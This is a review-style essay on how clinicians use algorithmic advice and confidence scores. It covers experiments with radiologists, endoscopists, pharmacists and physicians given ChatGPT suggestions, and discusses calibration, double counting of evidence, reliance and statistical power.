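Alignment might also make a score easier to learn to use. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) showed that with perfect alignment, the best policy is a cut-off on the score for each level of the user's confidence. With four levels of confidence and 100 possible scores, a user would have to learn four cut-offs instead of the right decision for each of 400 combinations. In simulations on data from the two earlier studies, algorithms that looked for cut-offs learned faster than one that treated every combination separately, except in the income task. No people took part in this learning test, and the proofs assume that the user finds out the truth after every decision. Clinicians often don't, because a patient they decide not to biopsy may never get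 a definite diagnosis.

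## How much weight clinicians give to an algorithm's estimate

Researchers can measure how much an algorithm's estimate changes a clinician's judgement by recording that judgement with and without the estimate. Two teams did this with doctors reading medical images and reached seemingly conflicting conclusions. In one study, radiologists gave the algorithm too little weight and on average gained nothing from it, while in the other, endoscopists followed a different algorithm selectively and became more accurate.

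### Chest X-rays with and without an algorithm

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026; first version 2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospitals. For each possible finding, they used a slider to give the probability that it was present. If they had not ruled it out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad categories: airspace opacity, where part of the lung looks abnormally white, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

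Radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, and whether they saw the probabilities from CheXpert, an algorithm trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. CheXpert uses only the image, so a radiologist with the history has information the algorithm lacks.

Most of these findings have no definitive test. As a reference, the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists for probabilities and counted a finding as present if their average was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with a panel. The participants worked under three designs:

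| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist did |
|---|---|---|
| Separate patients | 159 | Read 60 patients once each, 15 under each combination of history and algorithm |
| Same patients, weeks apart | 33 | Read 60 patients under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient |
| Second look | 35 | Read 50 patients without the algorithm, then again with it |

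In the separate-patients design, radiologists have no earlier reading of a patient to remember, but their judgements of the same patient can't be compared. In the other two designs, each radiologist judges the same patient both ways, so she may remember the case or benefit from a second look. The results were similar in all three.

The algorithm was better than 78% of the radiologists at separating patients with a finding from those without it. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and an ideal combination of its probabilities with the radiologists' would have scored 0.88. When radiologists saw the algorithm's probabilities, the gap between their estimates and the algorithm's shrank by 18%.

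Yet seeing the algorithm's probabilities did not bring the radiologists' estimates closer to the panel's verdicts. With only the X-ray, their estimates were on average 22.6 percentage points from the verdict, which was counted as 0% or 100%. Adding the algorithm's probabilities increased that distance by 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error. Adding the clinical history reduced it by 0.9 points. Under five other definitions of the correct answer, the algorithm's effect ranged from reducing the distance by 0.6 points to increasing it by 1.9.

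The algorithm's advantage over the radiologists depends more on how the correct answer is defined. Judged against the consensus of the other participants who had the clinical history, it outperformed only 43% of the radiologists rather than 78%, so they may have had less to gain from following it.

The average also combines effects in opposite directions. Radiologists did better with the algorithm when it gave a finding a probability below 20%, and worse when it gave a middling probability. It helped those who had been unsure on their own and worsened the performance of those who had been confident that a finding was absent. Agarwal and colleagues inferred from the radiologists' recommendations that the median radiologist considered a false positive half as bad as a false negative, which puts the threshold for follow-up at about 33%. That threshold is in the middle range, so errors there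 can easily change decisions.

### The comparison with Bayesian updating

A radiologist who understands what the algorithm's output is worth can't be worse off on average for seeing it, because she could always ignore it. The harm at middling probabilities therefore points to a mistake in how radiologists used the output. To identify it, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation that can be written in odds:

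Odds with the algorithm = (algorithm's likelihood ratio)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

For a Bayesian, the exponents b and d are both 1. A clinician whose b is below 1 reacts too little to the algorithm, and a d below 1 moves her own estimate toward 50%.

Nobody can observe what a radiologist notices in an X-ray, so the researchers used the probability she gave without the algorithm as a stand-in. This limited the analysis to the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without the algorithm. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from the radiologist's and the algorithm's probabilities together. Its predictions show how much the algorithm adds to what the radiologist already knows.

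The equation fit best with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. The clinician in the earlier example, whose initial estimate for a patient was 10%, should have raised it to 51% on seeing the score. With these exponents, the score's likelihood ratio of 9.3 counts as only 1.8, and she raises her estimate to about 21%.

Giving the algorithm too little weight wastes information, but it can't by itself explain why radiologists did worse. A radiologist whose only error is a low b adjusts her estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. If her decision changes at all, it changes to the one a perfect Bayesian would make. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for the case where d is exactly 1, and their estimate of d is close to that.

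Their explanation for the harm is double counting, since radiologists seem to treat the algorithm's evidence as independent of their own although both come from the same image. The researchers compared three versions of the equation:

| How radiologists treat the algorithm's evidence | b | d | Misfit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As independent of their own | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Allowing for overlap on the finding in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
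| Allowing for overlap across all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

A radiologist who ignores overlap can even move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a finding has a prevalence of 15% and a calibrated algorithm gives it a probability of 30%. Taken alone, that is a reason to think the finding more likely. But if the X-ray looks suspicious to her, and the algorithm usually gives such X-rays a probability of 60%, then 30% is a reason to lower her estimate. The participants made this kind of error when the algorithm gave a probability between 20% and 60%. On average they raised their estimates, whereas the best combination of the evidence would have lowered them.

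The researchers also sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist treated the algorithm's evidence as independent and gave it full weight:

| Effect of treating the evidence as independent | Share of readings | Observed change in distance from the panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Moves her the right way, and no further than it should | 25% | 9.5 points closer |
| Moves her the right way, but too far | 52% | 3.2 points further away |
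| Moves her the wrong way | 23% | 4.2 points further away |

The average effect is near zero because a large gain in a quarter of the readings and smaller losses in the rest almost cancel out.

When the algorithm was confident that a finding was absent, radiologists lowered their estimates and improved. That doesn't fit with a reluctance to lower estimates, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed finding, though such reluctance would explain why they raised their estimates at middling probabilities.

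The 0.26 is an uncertain measure of how much radiologists underweighted the algorithm, because their own probabilities may not have been calibrated. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with corrected probabilities, the weights were 0.60 for the algorithm and 0.64 for the radiologist's own evidence. The version that ignores overlap still fitted best, but on these figures radiologists underreacted almost equally to the algorithm and to their own evidence.

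Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should leave most cases either to the algorithm alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. Radiologists did better than the algorithm where it was uncertain, but seeing its probabilities made them worse in those cases. The recommendation would change if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, because many more cases would then be best read by a radiologist with the algorithm's help.

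### What the radiologists knew about the algorithm

The instructions described the algorithm as performing at or near expert level and gave its accuracy and discrimination for each finding. Participants saw 50 randomly chosen X-rays with its output and learned that it used only the image. Before starting, they had to answer a true-or-false question about whether a probability of 80% meant that the algorithm predicted that 80 of 100 such cases would have the finding. The instructions did not indicate whether 80 of 100 such cases actually had it.

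The algorithm's probabilities may not have been calibrated. Agarwal and colleagues publish no calibration curve, but they report that the probabilities averaged about 31% in the separate-patients design. The panel judged the two main findings present in about 15% of cases. If the 31% refers to the same two findings, the algorithm's probabilities were about twice as high as they should have been, judging by the panel's verdicts.

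Inflated scores alone would not make radiologists appear to underweight the algorithm, because the analysis measures how much evidence its output provided, regardless of the number shown. But they could explain some of the harm. A radiologist who took an inflated 35% at face value would raise her estimate for a patient whose true probability was lower, and the result would look much like double counting. The researchers leave open whether radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood the algorithm's output. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how doctors would use a score they knew to be calibrated.

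Simple distrust is a less likely explanation, since only 16% of participants thought the algorithm was inaccurate and 13% thought such a tool was unlikely to help in practice. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before. Lack of effort doesn't seem to be the cause either, because radiologists who could win a $120 bonus for accuracy did no better than the others.

### Which radiologists benefit

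About 48% of the radiologists improved with the algorithm on the two main findings. The researchers published the data as Collab-CXR so that others could investigate who benefits. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 of the participants on 15 diagnostic tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty, familiarity with AI tools and performance without assistance did not reliably predict who would benefit.

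Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used all 227 radiologists and also measured how well they judged their own accuracy. He converted each probability into a yes-or-no diagnosis using a 50% cutoff and took the probability of the chosen diagnosis as the radiologist's confidence, so an estimate of 10% became a diagnosis of "absent" with 90% confidence. He measured calibration as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and her accuracy when working alone. A smaller gap meant better calibration.

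Accuracy was 90.09% without the algorithm and 90.61% with it. These figures are high partly because they cover 15 findings, most of which were absent in most patients. In Agarwal's analysis of the two main categories, only 73% of recommendations on treatment or follow-up matched the panel's verdict. The half-point gain also includes any effect of seeing a case a second time, because every assisted reading was a repeat.

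Martin then compared radiologists who differed in unassisted accuracy or calibration, but not both. Among those with similar calibration, radiologists whose accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 0.69 points less from the algorithm, presumably because they had fewer errors to correct. Among those with similar accuracy, radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more. Accuracy considered alone had a weaker association with the gain (0.34 points), which may be why Yu's team found no consistent pattern.

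This fits an earlier experiment by Andrew Caplin and colleagues, including Martin, in which online participants judged whether people in photographs were over 21. Less accurate participants gained more from AI, and among equally accurate participants, those who were better calibrated gained more. A plausible reason is that people who know when they are likely to be wrong can better judge when to take advice.

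Martin stresses that his result is an association. It doesn't show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them use an algorithm, because better-calibrated radiologists may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they think about probabilities. The result is also fragile, since the link with calibration was clear in the second-look design but not statistically significant in either of the others taken alone. The link also lost significance when Martin replaced his measure with the expected calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy within each band of confidence. His own measure compares only average confidence with average accuracy, so a radiologist who is overconfident on half her cases and underconfident on the rest could appear perfectly calibrated.

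Experiments like these last hours or weeks, but the weight clinicians give an algorithm may change over a longer period. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced software that flags pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the flags at first and 12% by the second year. Some rejected half the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them.

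The share of rejected flags might have fallen because radiologists came to trust the software, but the hospital records include no comparable judgements made without it. A radiologist who agrees with a flag may have seen the embolism herself. The share could also have fallen because the software improved or the mix of patients changed.

### Endoscopists and a label that changes

Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They asked 21 endoscopists to watch 504 video clips of real colonoscopies and judge whether each growth in the bowel was an adenoma, which can become cancerous. Laboratory examination of the tissue had established the correct diagnosis. In the first session, software drew a box around the growth. In the second, at least two weeks later, it also displayed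 a diagnosis.

The endoscopists' accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2% when they saw the software's diagnosis. Seeing a correct diagnosis multiplied the odds that an endoscopist was right by 3.48, while seeing a wrong one divided those odds by 1.85. Endoscopists followed good advice more readily than bad, and the software was right about 85% of the time when it gave a clear answer.

The endoscopists saw no confidence score. The software displayed "adenoma", "non-adenoma", "no prediction" or "analyzing", and the label could change from one moment to the next as the clip played. Asked how confident the software was, endoscopists judged by how steady its diagnosis was and how often it made no prediction, much as they might notice a colleague hesitating. Their ratings turned out to be informative:

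| Software's confidence, as rated by the endoscopist | Software's accuracy | Initial disagreements in which the endoscopist switched to its diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 67% | 28% |
| Low | 72% | 44% |
| High | 86% | 83% |
| Very high | 91% | 89% |

Endoscopists' confidence in their own first diagnosis mattered less. They switched in 60% of disagreements with the algorithm when that confidence had been very high and in 70% when it had been very low. Reverberi and colleagues call this behaviour "Bayesian-like" because the endoscopists weighed each opinion by how reliable it seemed in that case.

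Some of the pattern in the table may reflect causation in the opposite direction. Endoscopists rated the software's confidence in the same session as they gave their final diagnosis, so being persuaded by its advice may have led them to rate it as more confident. This can't explain the whole pattern, because the ratings also tracked the software's accuracy and nobody told the endoscopists which diagnoses were correct. The session without advice always came first, so practice could account for part of the improvement, although the lack of feedback makes a large practice effect less likely.

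Seeing the software's diagnosis mainly helped beginners. It multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.61 for endoscopists who had performed fewer than 500 colonoscopies and by 1.15 for experts. Experts were also more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis of adenoma, which is a false positive. Reverberi and colleagues interpret this as caution, because missing an adenoma is the worse mistake.

### How both findings can be right

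The two teams judged clinicians by different standards. Reverberi and colleagues tested whether endoscopists changed their judgments more when the software's output seemed certain and they were unsure, but did not calculate how much each endoscopist should have changed. A radiologist who gives an algorithm a quarter of the weight it deserves could pass the same test, because she would still change her judgment more in response to stronger evidence. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment also did better with the algorithm when its estimate strongly indicated that a finding was absent or when they had been unsure.

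The endoscopists may have made the same errors as the radiologists. Their evidence overlapped with the software's because both watched the same video, but Reverberi and colleagues did not estimate whether the endoscopists allowed for this overlap. Ideally combining the endoscopists' and the software's opinions might have raised accuracy well beyond 80.2%.

The results also look closer on a common scale. By Martin's yes-or-no measure, the algorithm multiplied the radiologists' odds of being right by about 1.06. The equivalent figure for expert endoscopists was 1.15, with a margin of error extending down to 1.01. The comparison is rough because Reverberi's model adjusts for differences between growths and between endoscopists. The clearest contrast is with the inexperienced endoscopists, who were less accurate to begin with and had more to gain from software that outperformed them.

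The form of the advice may matter too. CheXpert gave the radiologists a number for every case, including the mid-range probabilities that made their judgements worse. The endoscopists got a label that wavered or disappeared when the software had trouble, which may have helped them recognise when to rely on their own judgement. Neither team compared the same advice with and without a stated confidence, so the effect of displaying confidence is unknown.

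## Trials that show clinicians a confidence score

Researchers have tested the effect of confidence scores directly by giving endoscopists, pharmacists and physicians the same advice with and without a score. Only the endoscopists saw a score that its developers describe as calibrated.

These experiments measured trust, reliance and accuracy. Trust is how reliable clinicians say they find the software, usually on a rating scale. Reliance is how often they follow its advice, and accuracy is how often their final answer is right. Some papers use "trust" to mean reliance, but a score can raise trust while lowering reliance or accuracy.

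### Endoscopists and a score from 0 to 100

In *Appropriate trust in artificial intelligence for the optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps* (van der Zander, Roumans and colleagues, 2024), 23 endoscopists diagnosed 60 bowel polyps. They first diagnosed a polyp on their own, then immediately saw it again with the software's prediction, benign or premalignant, and gave a final diagnosis. Only some predictions came with a calibrated confidence score. The software's help was mandatory for half the polyps and optional for the rest. The correct diagnoses came from laboratory examination of the tissue.

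The endoscopists' accuracy rose from 69.3% before they saw the software's predictions to 76.6% afterwards. These figures combine predictions shown with and without a confidence score. The paper's abstract doesn't report accuracy separately for each, so the figures show that the software helped but not whether the score contributed to the improvement.

According to the abstract, endoscopists initially disagreed with the software 501 times and switched to its answer in 183 of those cases (36.5%). They switched less often when the prediction came with a score, except when the score was above 60.

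The scale may have caused some of this reluctance. A score of 0 meant a benign prediction and 100 a premalignant one, so the number expressed the probability of disease. But the researchers called it a confidence score, and the summary of van der Zander's thesis, *Improving optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps* (2025), describes it as the software's degree of certainty about its prediction. The table shows how much the two readings differ, assuming the software switched from "benign" to "premalignant" at 50.

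| Score on screen | Prediction | Chance that the prediction is right | Chance if the reader takes the score for confidence in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Benign | 95% | 5% |
| 40 | Benign | 60% | 40% |
| 60 | Premalignant | 60% | 60% |
| 95 | Premalignant | 95% | 95% |

The readings of the scale conflict only for benign predictions. An endoscopist who misread it would dismiss a benign prediction with a score of 5, even though that prediction is very reliable. She would not make this mistake with scores above 60, where every prediction is premalignant.

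Sensible caution could produce a similar result. A score of 40 beside a benign prediction reveals a 40% chance that the polyp is premalignant, which is a good reason not to accept the prediction. But if caution were the whole explanation, a score near 0 should have made endoscopists more willing to accept a benign prediction. According to the thesis summary, showing the score increased reliance on the prediction only when the score was high, meaning a confident premalignant prediction. Misreading the score therefore seems more likely, although endoscopists may also demand more evidence before they call any polyp harmless. Nobody appears to have asked them how they interpreted very low scores.

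### How often the endoscopists should have switched

Van der Zander's team defined appropriate trust as using correct predictions and disregarding incorrect ones. They found it in 244 of the 501 disagreements (48.7%) and concluded that it was common. But with only two possible diagnoses, someone who tossed a coin at each disagreement would be right half the time.

The published totals allow a rough reconstruction if we assume that all 23 endoscopists diagnosed all 60 polyps and changed their diagnoses only when the software disagreed with them. They would then have made 1,380 diagnoses, and a gain of 7.3 points would mean about 101 more correct ones. The 183 switches would have corrected about 142 errors and introduced about 41. The other 102 or so of the 244 appropriate responses would be cases in which an endoscopist rightly kept her own diagnosis.

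| | Switched to the software's answer | Kept her own | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software right | 142 | 216 | 358 |
| Software wrong | 41 | 102 | 143 |
| All disagreements | 183 | 318 | 501 |

By these estimates, the software was right in 71% of the disagreements. An endoscopist who always switched to the software's answer would have done much better than these endoscopists did by weighing each case. Under-reliance was about five times as common as over-reliance. A score that makes endoscopists more sceptical will therefore tend to lower their accuracy, unless it directs their scepticism at the incorrect predictions.

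Under-reliance was also more common than over-reliance in a larger experiment that showed no confidence score. Thijssen, Schreuder and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the trust in artificial intelligence by endoscopists*, showed 78 endoscopists videos of bowel growths, some of them early cancers, and then gave them simulated AI diagnoses. The endoscopists kept a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice in 10.7% of cases and abandoned a correct one for wrong advice in 4.7%. Their accuracy rose from 71.4% to 73.7%.

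The simulated software had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and 28% of the videos in the full test showed cancer. If cancer was equally common in the videos shown with advice, about 46% of the software's cancer diagnoses were false positives. The endoscopists could not have calculated this because they knew neither the accuracy figures nor the prevalence.

Thijssen's results also show why a gain in diagnostic accuracy may not improve treatment. The share of correct treatment choices went from 67.6% to 66.8%, a change well within the margin of error. Correct diagnoses rose by only about 63, while diagnoses that were both correct and highly confident rose by 165. The advice mostly made endoscopists more confident in diagnoses they already had right. The abstract doesn't report the corresponding change in highly confident wrong diagnoses.

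### Pharmacists and a histogram

Pharmacists check that the pills in a vial are the ones the doctor prescribed. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) had thirty American pharmacists do this on a screen, comparing photographs of filled vials with reference images and accepting or rejecting each vial. The pharmacists checked 100 vials unaided and 100 with help from a neural network that identifies pills.

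Fifteen of the pharmacists received plain advice as four boxes showing whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and scored line matched the prescription. Four green boxes meant "accept", and anything else meant "reject". The other 15 saw the same boxes and a histogram. The software made the histogram by analysing the photograph 50 times, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and plotting the resulting probabilities. A single green peak meant that the runs agreed, and a spread of colours meant that they disagreed.

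The next table gives the share of correct decisions for each combination of vial and advice. Pharmacists without help saw no advice, so each of their two figures appears twice.

| Drug in the vial | Software's advice | Vials per pharmacist | No help | Plain advice | Advice with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accept (correct) | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right | Reject (wrong) | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
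| Wrong | Reject (correct) | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong | Accept (wrong) | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All vials | | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The pharmacists who saw the histogram did slightly worse overall than those who saw plain advice, although they did better in three of the four situations. They did worse in the most common situation, when the vial held the right drug and the software approved it. They rejected 5.9% of these vials, compared with 0.8% under plain advice.

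When the advice was to approve the wrong drug, pharmacists shown the histogram made 25 of 30 decisions correctly (83.3%), and those given plain advice made 23 of 30 correctly (76.7%). Each pharmacist saw only two such vials. A difference of two decisions can't establish that the histogram "acted as a safeguard" against wrong advice, a claim Lester and colleagues stress.

The histogram also seems to have given no warning in those cases. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same experiment, reports that the plots for the wrongly approved drugs showed high certainty. A pharmacist who took them at face value had more reason to accept the wrong pills.

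The vials that the software rightly rejected provide better evidence, because there were 22 of them per pharmacist. Combining those with the wrong approvals gives the number of mistakes of each kind:

| Mistakes per 100 vials | No help | Plain advice | Advice with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug accepted | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Right drug rejected | 4.1 | 3.5 | 5.7 |

With the histogram, participants accepted about one fewer wrong drug per 100 vials than with plain advice, but needlessly rejected about two more vials. If this difference is real, the histogram is worth using if dispensing the wrong drug is more than about twice as bad as rechecking a good vial. Lester and colleagues argue that it is, because a wrong drug can kill, while a second check takes time.

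That trade depends on how rare wrong vials are, and they were common in the experiment, at 24 in every 100. The researchers cite an error rate of 1.5% for dispensed prescriptions. Suppose that 15 of every 1,000 vials hold the wrong drug and that pharmacists react to each kind of advice as they did in the experiment. With the histogram, they would catch less than one additional wrong drug per 1,000 vials and reject almost 50 more good ones. Pharmacists who rarely saw an error would probably become more willing to accept vials, so they might reject fewer good ones than this, but the experiment's balance of benefit and harm does not apply to a real pharmacy.

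### False alarms about pills

The software recommended rejecting 38 of the 100 vials, but 16 of those 38 held the right drug. If a "reject" counts as a positive result, the false-positive risk was 42%.

The experimenters created most of those errors. The network identifies 98.46% of pills correctly in ordinary use, and Lester and colleagues lowered this to 79% by selecting photographs that it had got wrong, so that they could see how pharmacists reacted. (Kim and colleagues give the accuracy as 82%. The software misidentified the pills in 21 vials, but in three of these it still correctly advised rejection, because the vial did hold the wrong drug.)

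Even at 98.46% accuracy, roughly half the software's rejections would be false if 15 in 1,000 vials were wrong, because it would also reject about 15 of the 985 good ones. A trustworthy confidence score beside each alert could help a pharmacist.

Neither Lester's team nor Kim's reports whether the histogram's probabilities were calibrated. Selecting extra errors for the experiment would have spoiled the calibration anyway, because it lowered the network's accuracy from 98.46% to 79% and so divided the odds of being right by 17. If the network was perfectly calibrated in ordinary use, and the experimenters drew at random from its correct and incorrect identifications, an identification with a probability of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, would have been right only about 85% of the time in the experiment.

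It is also unclear what the probabilities referred to. Kim and colleagues describe them as belonging to the drug that the software had identified. A third paper on the experiment, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025), describes each as the likelihood that this drug matched the prescription. If the vial clearly holds the wrong pills, the identification has a high probability but a match has a low one. The pharmacists faced the same ambiguity as the endoscopists, though they saw a picture instead of a number.

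Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram made pharmacists more cautious, so they rejected more vials whatever the advice. This fits three rows of the table but not the false alarms, where pharmacists with the histogram rejected fewer good vials than those with plain advice (13.8% against 18.8%). Some of them may have noticed the software's low confidence and overruled its advice, as designers hope people will when shown a confidence display.

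Differences between the pharmacists may also have contributed, since each used only one display. The histogram group was younger, with an average age of 36 compared with 43, and only one of its members had worked for more than 20 years, compared with five in the other group. The comparison with unaided pharmacists is also weaker than it looks, because the vials checked without help were different from those checked with it, and the order within each block never changed.

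The endoscopists may have refused to switch so often partly because they had just committed to a diagnosis, whereas the pharmacists saw the advice before deciding. Lester and colleagues cite an experiment by Fogliato's team in which veterinary radiologists agreed less with AI advice, right or wrong, when it arrived after their first decision. In Reverberi's study, endoscopists made their two diagnoses at least two weeks apart and switched in most disagreements.

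### Trust that rises while reliance falls

Kim and colleagues analysed what the pharmacists said about the software. After each vial, the pharmacists learned whether their decision had been correct and whether the vial held the right drug. They then rated their trust in the software from "not at all" to "completely".

By the end, pharmacists with the histogram trusted the software more than those without it, but the evidence is weak. The p-value was 0.04 on a one-tailed test, which considers only a difference in the predicted direction, and would be about 0.07 on a two-tailed test. Average trust over the whole block was 76.9 out of 100 with the histogram and 70.3 without, a difference that chance could easily produce.

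The changes in trust from vial to vial are more informative. When the software approved the right drug, the plot was always a solid green bar, and trust rose more among the pharmacists who saw it than in the other group. When the software approved the wrong drug, the plot showed just as much certainty, and trust fell further among those who saw it. Kim and colleagues think it fell further because the plot had shown high confidence in a wrong answer. If they are right, an overconfident score may damage trust in the software more than showing no score.

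Pharmacists with the histogram also lost trust when the software correctly rejected a wrong drug, while trust rose in the group with plain advice. Sixteen of the 22 plots for these vials had a wide spread of colours, which made the software look unsure even though it was right. One pharmacist said that red in the plot "made me double check". The histogram group still rejected more of these wrong drugs than the other pharmacists did. Their doubts about the software seem to have led them to recheck the pills and find the mismatch themselves.

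Over the whole experiment, the histogram group reported somewhat higher trust than the group given plain advice, but followed correct approvals less often and made slightly more mistakes. Measuring only trust would therefore have made the histogram look like the better display.

The evidence on effort is mixed. Lester and colleagues found that pharmacists decided faster with the histogram in all four situations, by 0.3 to 1.9 seconds per vial. Tsai and colleagues tracked the same pharmacists' eyes through their webcams and found that they looked longer at the pill photographs when they had the histogram. Tsai's team warns that such displays may add to a pharmacist's mental load. A person can look longer at one part of the screen and still finish sooner, but neither team reconciles the two results. Tsai's team also discarded trials with outlying gaze times, leaving 2,756 of the 3,000 aided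 trials, so the two analyses do not cover exactly the same decisions.

Participants got immediate feedback and could learn within an hour how often a green plot was right, which limits how far these results apply to real pharmacies. A pharmacist who accepts a wrong vial at work may never find out, or may find out weeks later from an injured patient.

### A traffic light beside ChatGPT's advice

Large language models pose the problem in a different form, because their fluent explanations sound equally sure whether they are right or wrong. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, diagnosed six invented cases. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Researchers planted clinically significant errors in one group's suggestions. Despite their training, the physicians in that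 group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given suggestions without planted errors.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to prevent this. The trial randomly assigned 72 physicians to evaluate six cases with or without a "nudge", a cue meant to change behaviour without restricting choices. All the physicians had trained in using AI and could consult written recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

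The nudge had two parts. One stated ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks, which was the same for every case. The other did show confidence case by case, as a numerical rating and a coloured light. The trial's registry entry, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces, explains how the researchers planned to set the colour. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the light:

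| Average rating | Light |
|---|---|
| Below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy | Red |
| At or above it, but under 100% | Orange |
| 100% | Green |

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Blinded reviewers marked the answers. The score gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps, so a gain of 7.6 points does not mean that 7.6% more diagnoses were right.

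This is the most encouraging result among the trials, but it provides little evidence about calibrated scores. The rating came from asking language models how confident they were, and Qazi and colleagues report no check of its calibration. The light also compared each rating with ChatGPT's average accuracy on the benchmark. If that average were 90%, a recommendation rated 85% would get a red light, even though it would be right 85% of the time if the rating were calibrated. A physician who took red to mean "wrong" would often discard good advice.

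The same physicians saw both the case-by-case rating and the benchmark figure, so the trial can't separate their effects. A general reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes might have produced much of the gain. Testing this would require a third group that saw only the benchmark figure.

The abstract also reports a single difference for all six cases, combining the flawed recommendations with the sound ones. If the nudge worked only by exposing errors, the average gain in the three flawed cases was about 15 points. If it made physicians think harder in general, the gain would be spread over all six. It could also have helped a good deal in the flawed cases but done some harm in the sound ones, as the histogram did when pharmacists rejected good vials. Only the first and last possibilities involve how well physicians told good advice from bad.

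The planted errors may have made the light unusually useful. A language model can probably detect an error that a researcher inserted more easily than one that language models tend to make themselves. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, also generated the recommendations, so it could well have given a high rating to a natural mistake by ChatGPT.

According to the registry entry, physicians saw the cues only if they opened the panel with ChatGPT's recommendation. If some never opened it, as in the earlier trial, the 7.6-point effect is an average that includes physicians who never saw the cues, and the effect on those who did would be larger.

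### What samples of this size can detect

Researchers usually want a trial to have at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. None of these trials has close to that chance of detecting the small differences a confidence score is likely to make.

The comparison of wrongly approved drugs is the extreme case, with 30 decisions per group. The 95% confidence interval for the 6.7-point difference runs from about 14 points in favour of plain advice to 27 points in favour of the histogram. Detecting a true difference of 6.7 points would take about 560 decisions with each display, or 280 pharmacists per group at two vials each. These figures treat every decision as independent, but decisions by the same pharmacist tend to be alike, so the number needed is higher.

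The trust ratings provided more data, but still from only 15 people per group. Because the pharmacists' average ratings varied so widely, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more on the 100-point scale, and the observed difference was 6.6. The lack of a significant effect on average trust is therefore not evidence that the histogram left trust unchanged.

If half of the endoscopists' 1,380 diagnoses had come with a score, the experiment could have reliably detected a difference in accuracy of about 6 points or more between the two displays. That is nearly as large as the 7.3 points that endoscopists gained from the software and the score together. A score that added 2 points would be valuable to patients, but its effect would probably go unnoticed in a study of this size. Changes in reliance would be just as hard to detect, because only the 501 disagreements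 are informative. The rate at which endoscopists switched would have to change by about 12 points to be reliably detected.

The nudge trial recruited more people than the 50 in its registry entry, and its result is statistically significant. But its margin of error was about 6 points either way, so it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was 9 points or more. Statistically significant results from trials with less than 80% power tend to overstate the effect, so the true gain may well be smaller than 7.6 points.

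## Probabilities with explanations, and predictions withheld

Language models usually give reasons with their answers, so a clinician who sees a model's stated probability will often also read an argument for the answer, and the argument may sway her more than the number does. Developers can also leave the number out and hide any prediction that is likely to be wrong, a method called selective prediction. An experiment with medical students tested probabilities shown with explanations, and one with hospital clinicians tested selective prediction.

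### GPT-4o's advice on prescriptions

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a teaching hospital in Wuhan. Each student read 15 cases from a bank of 817 exam questions. Every case listed five drugs, one of which was correct. The student divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, then did so again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the questions in the bank. Without advice, the students averaged 61.7% on ten similar questions.

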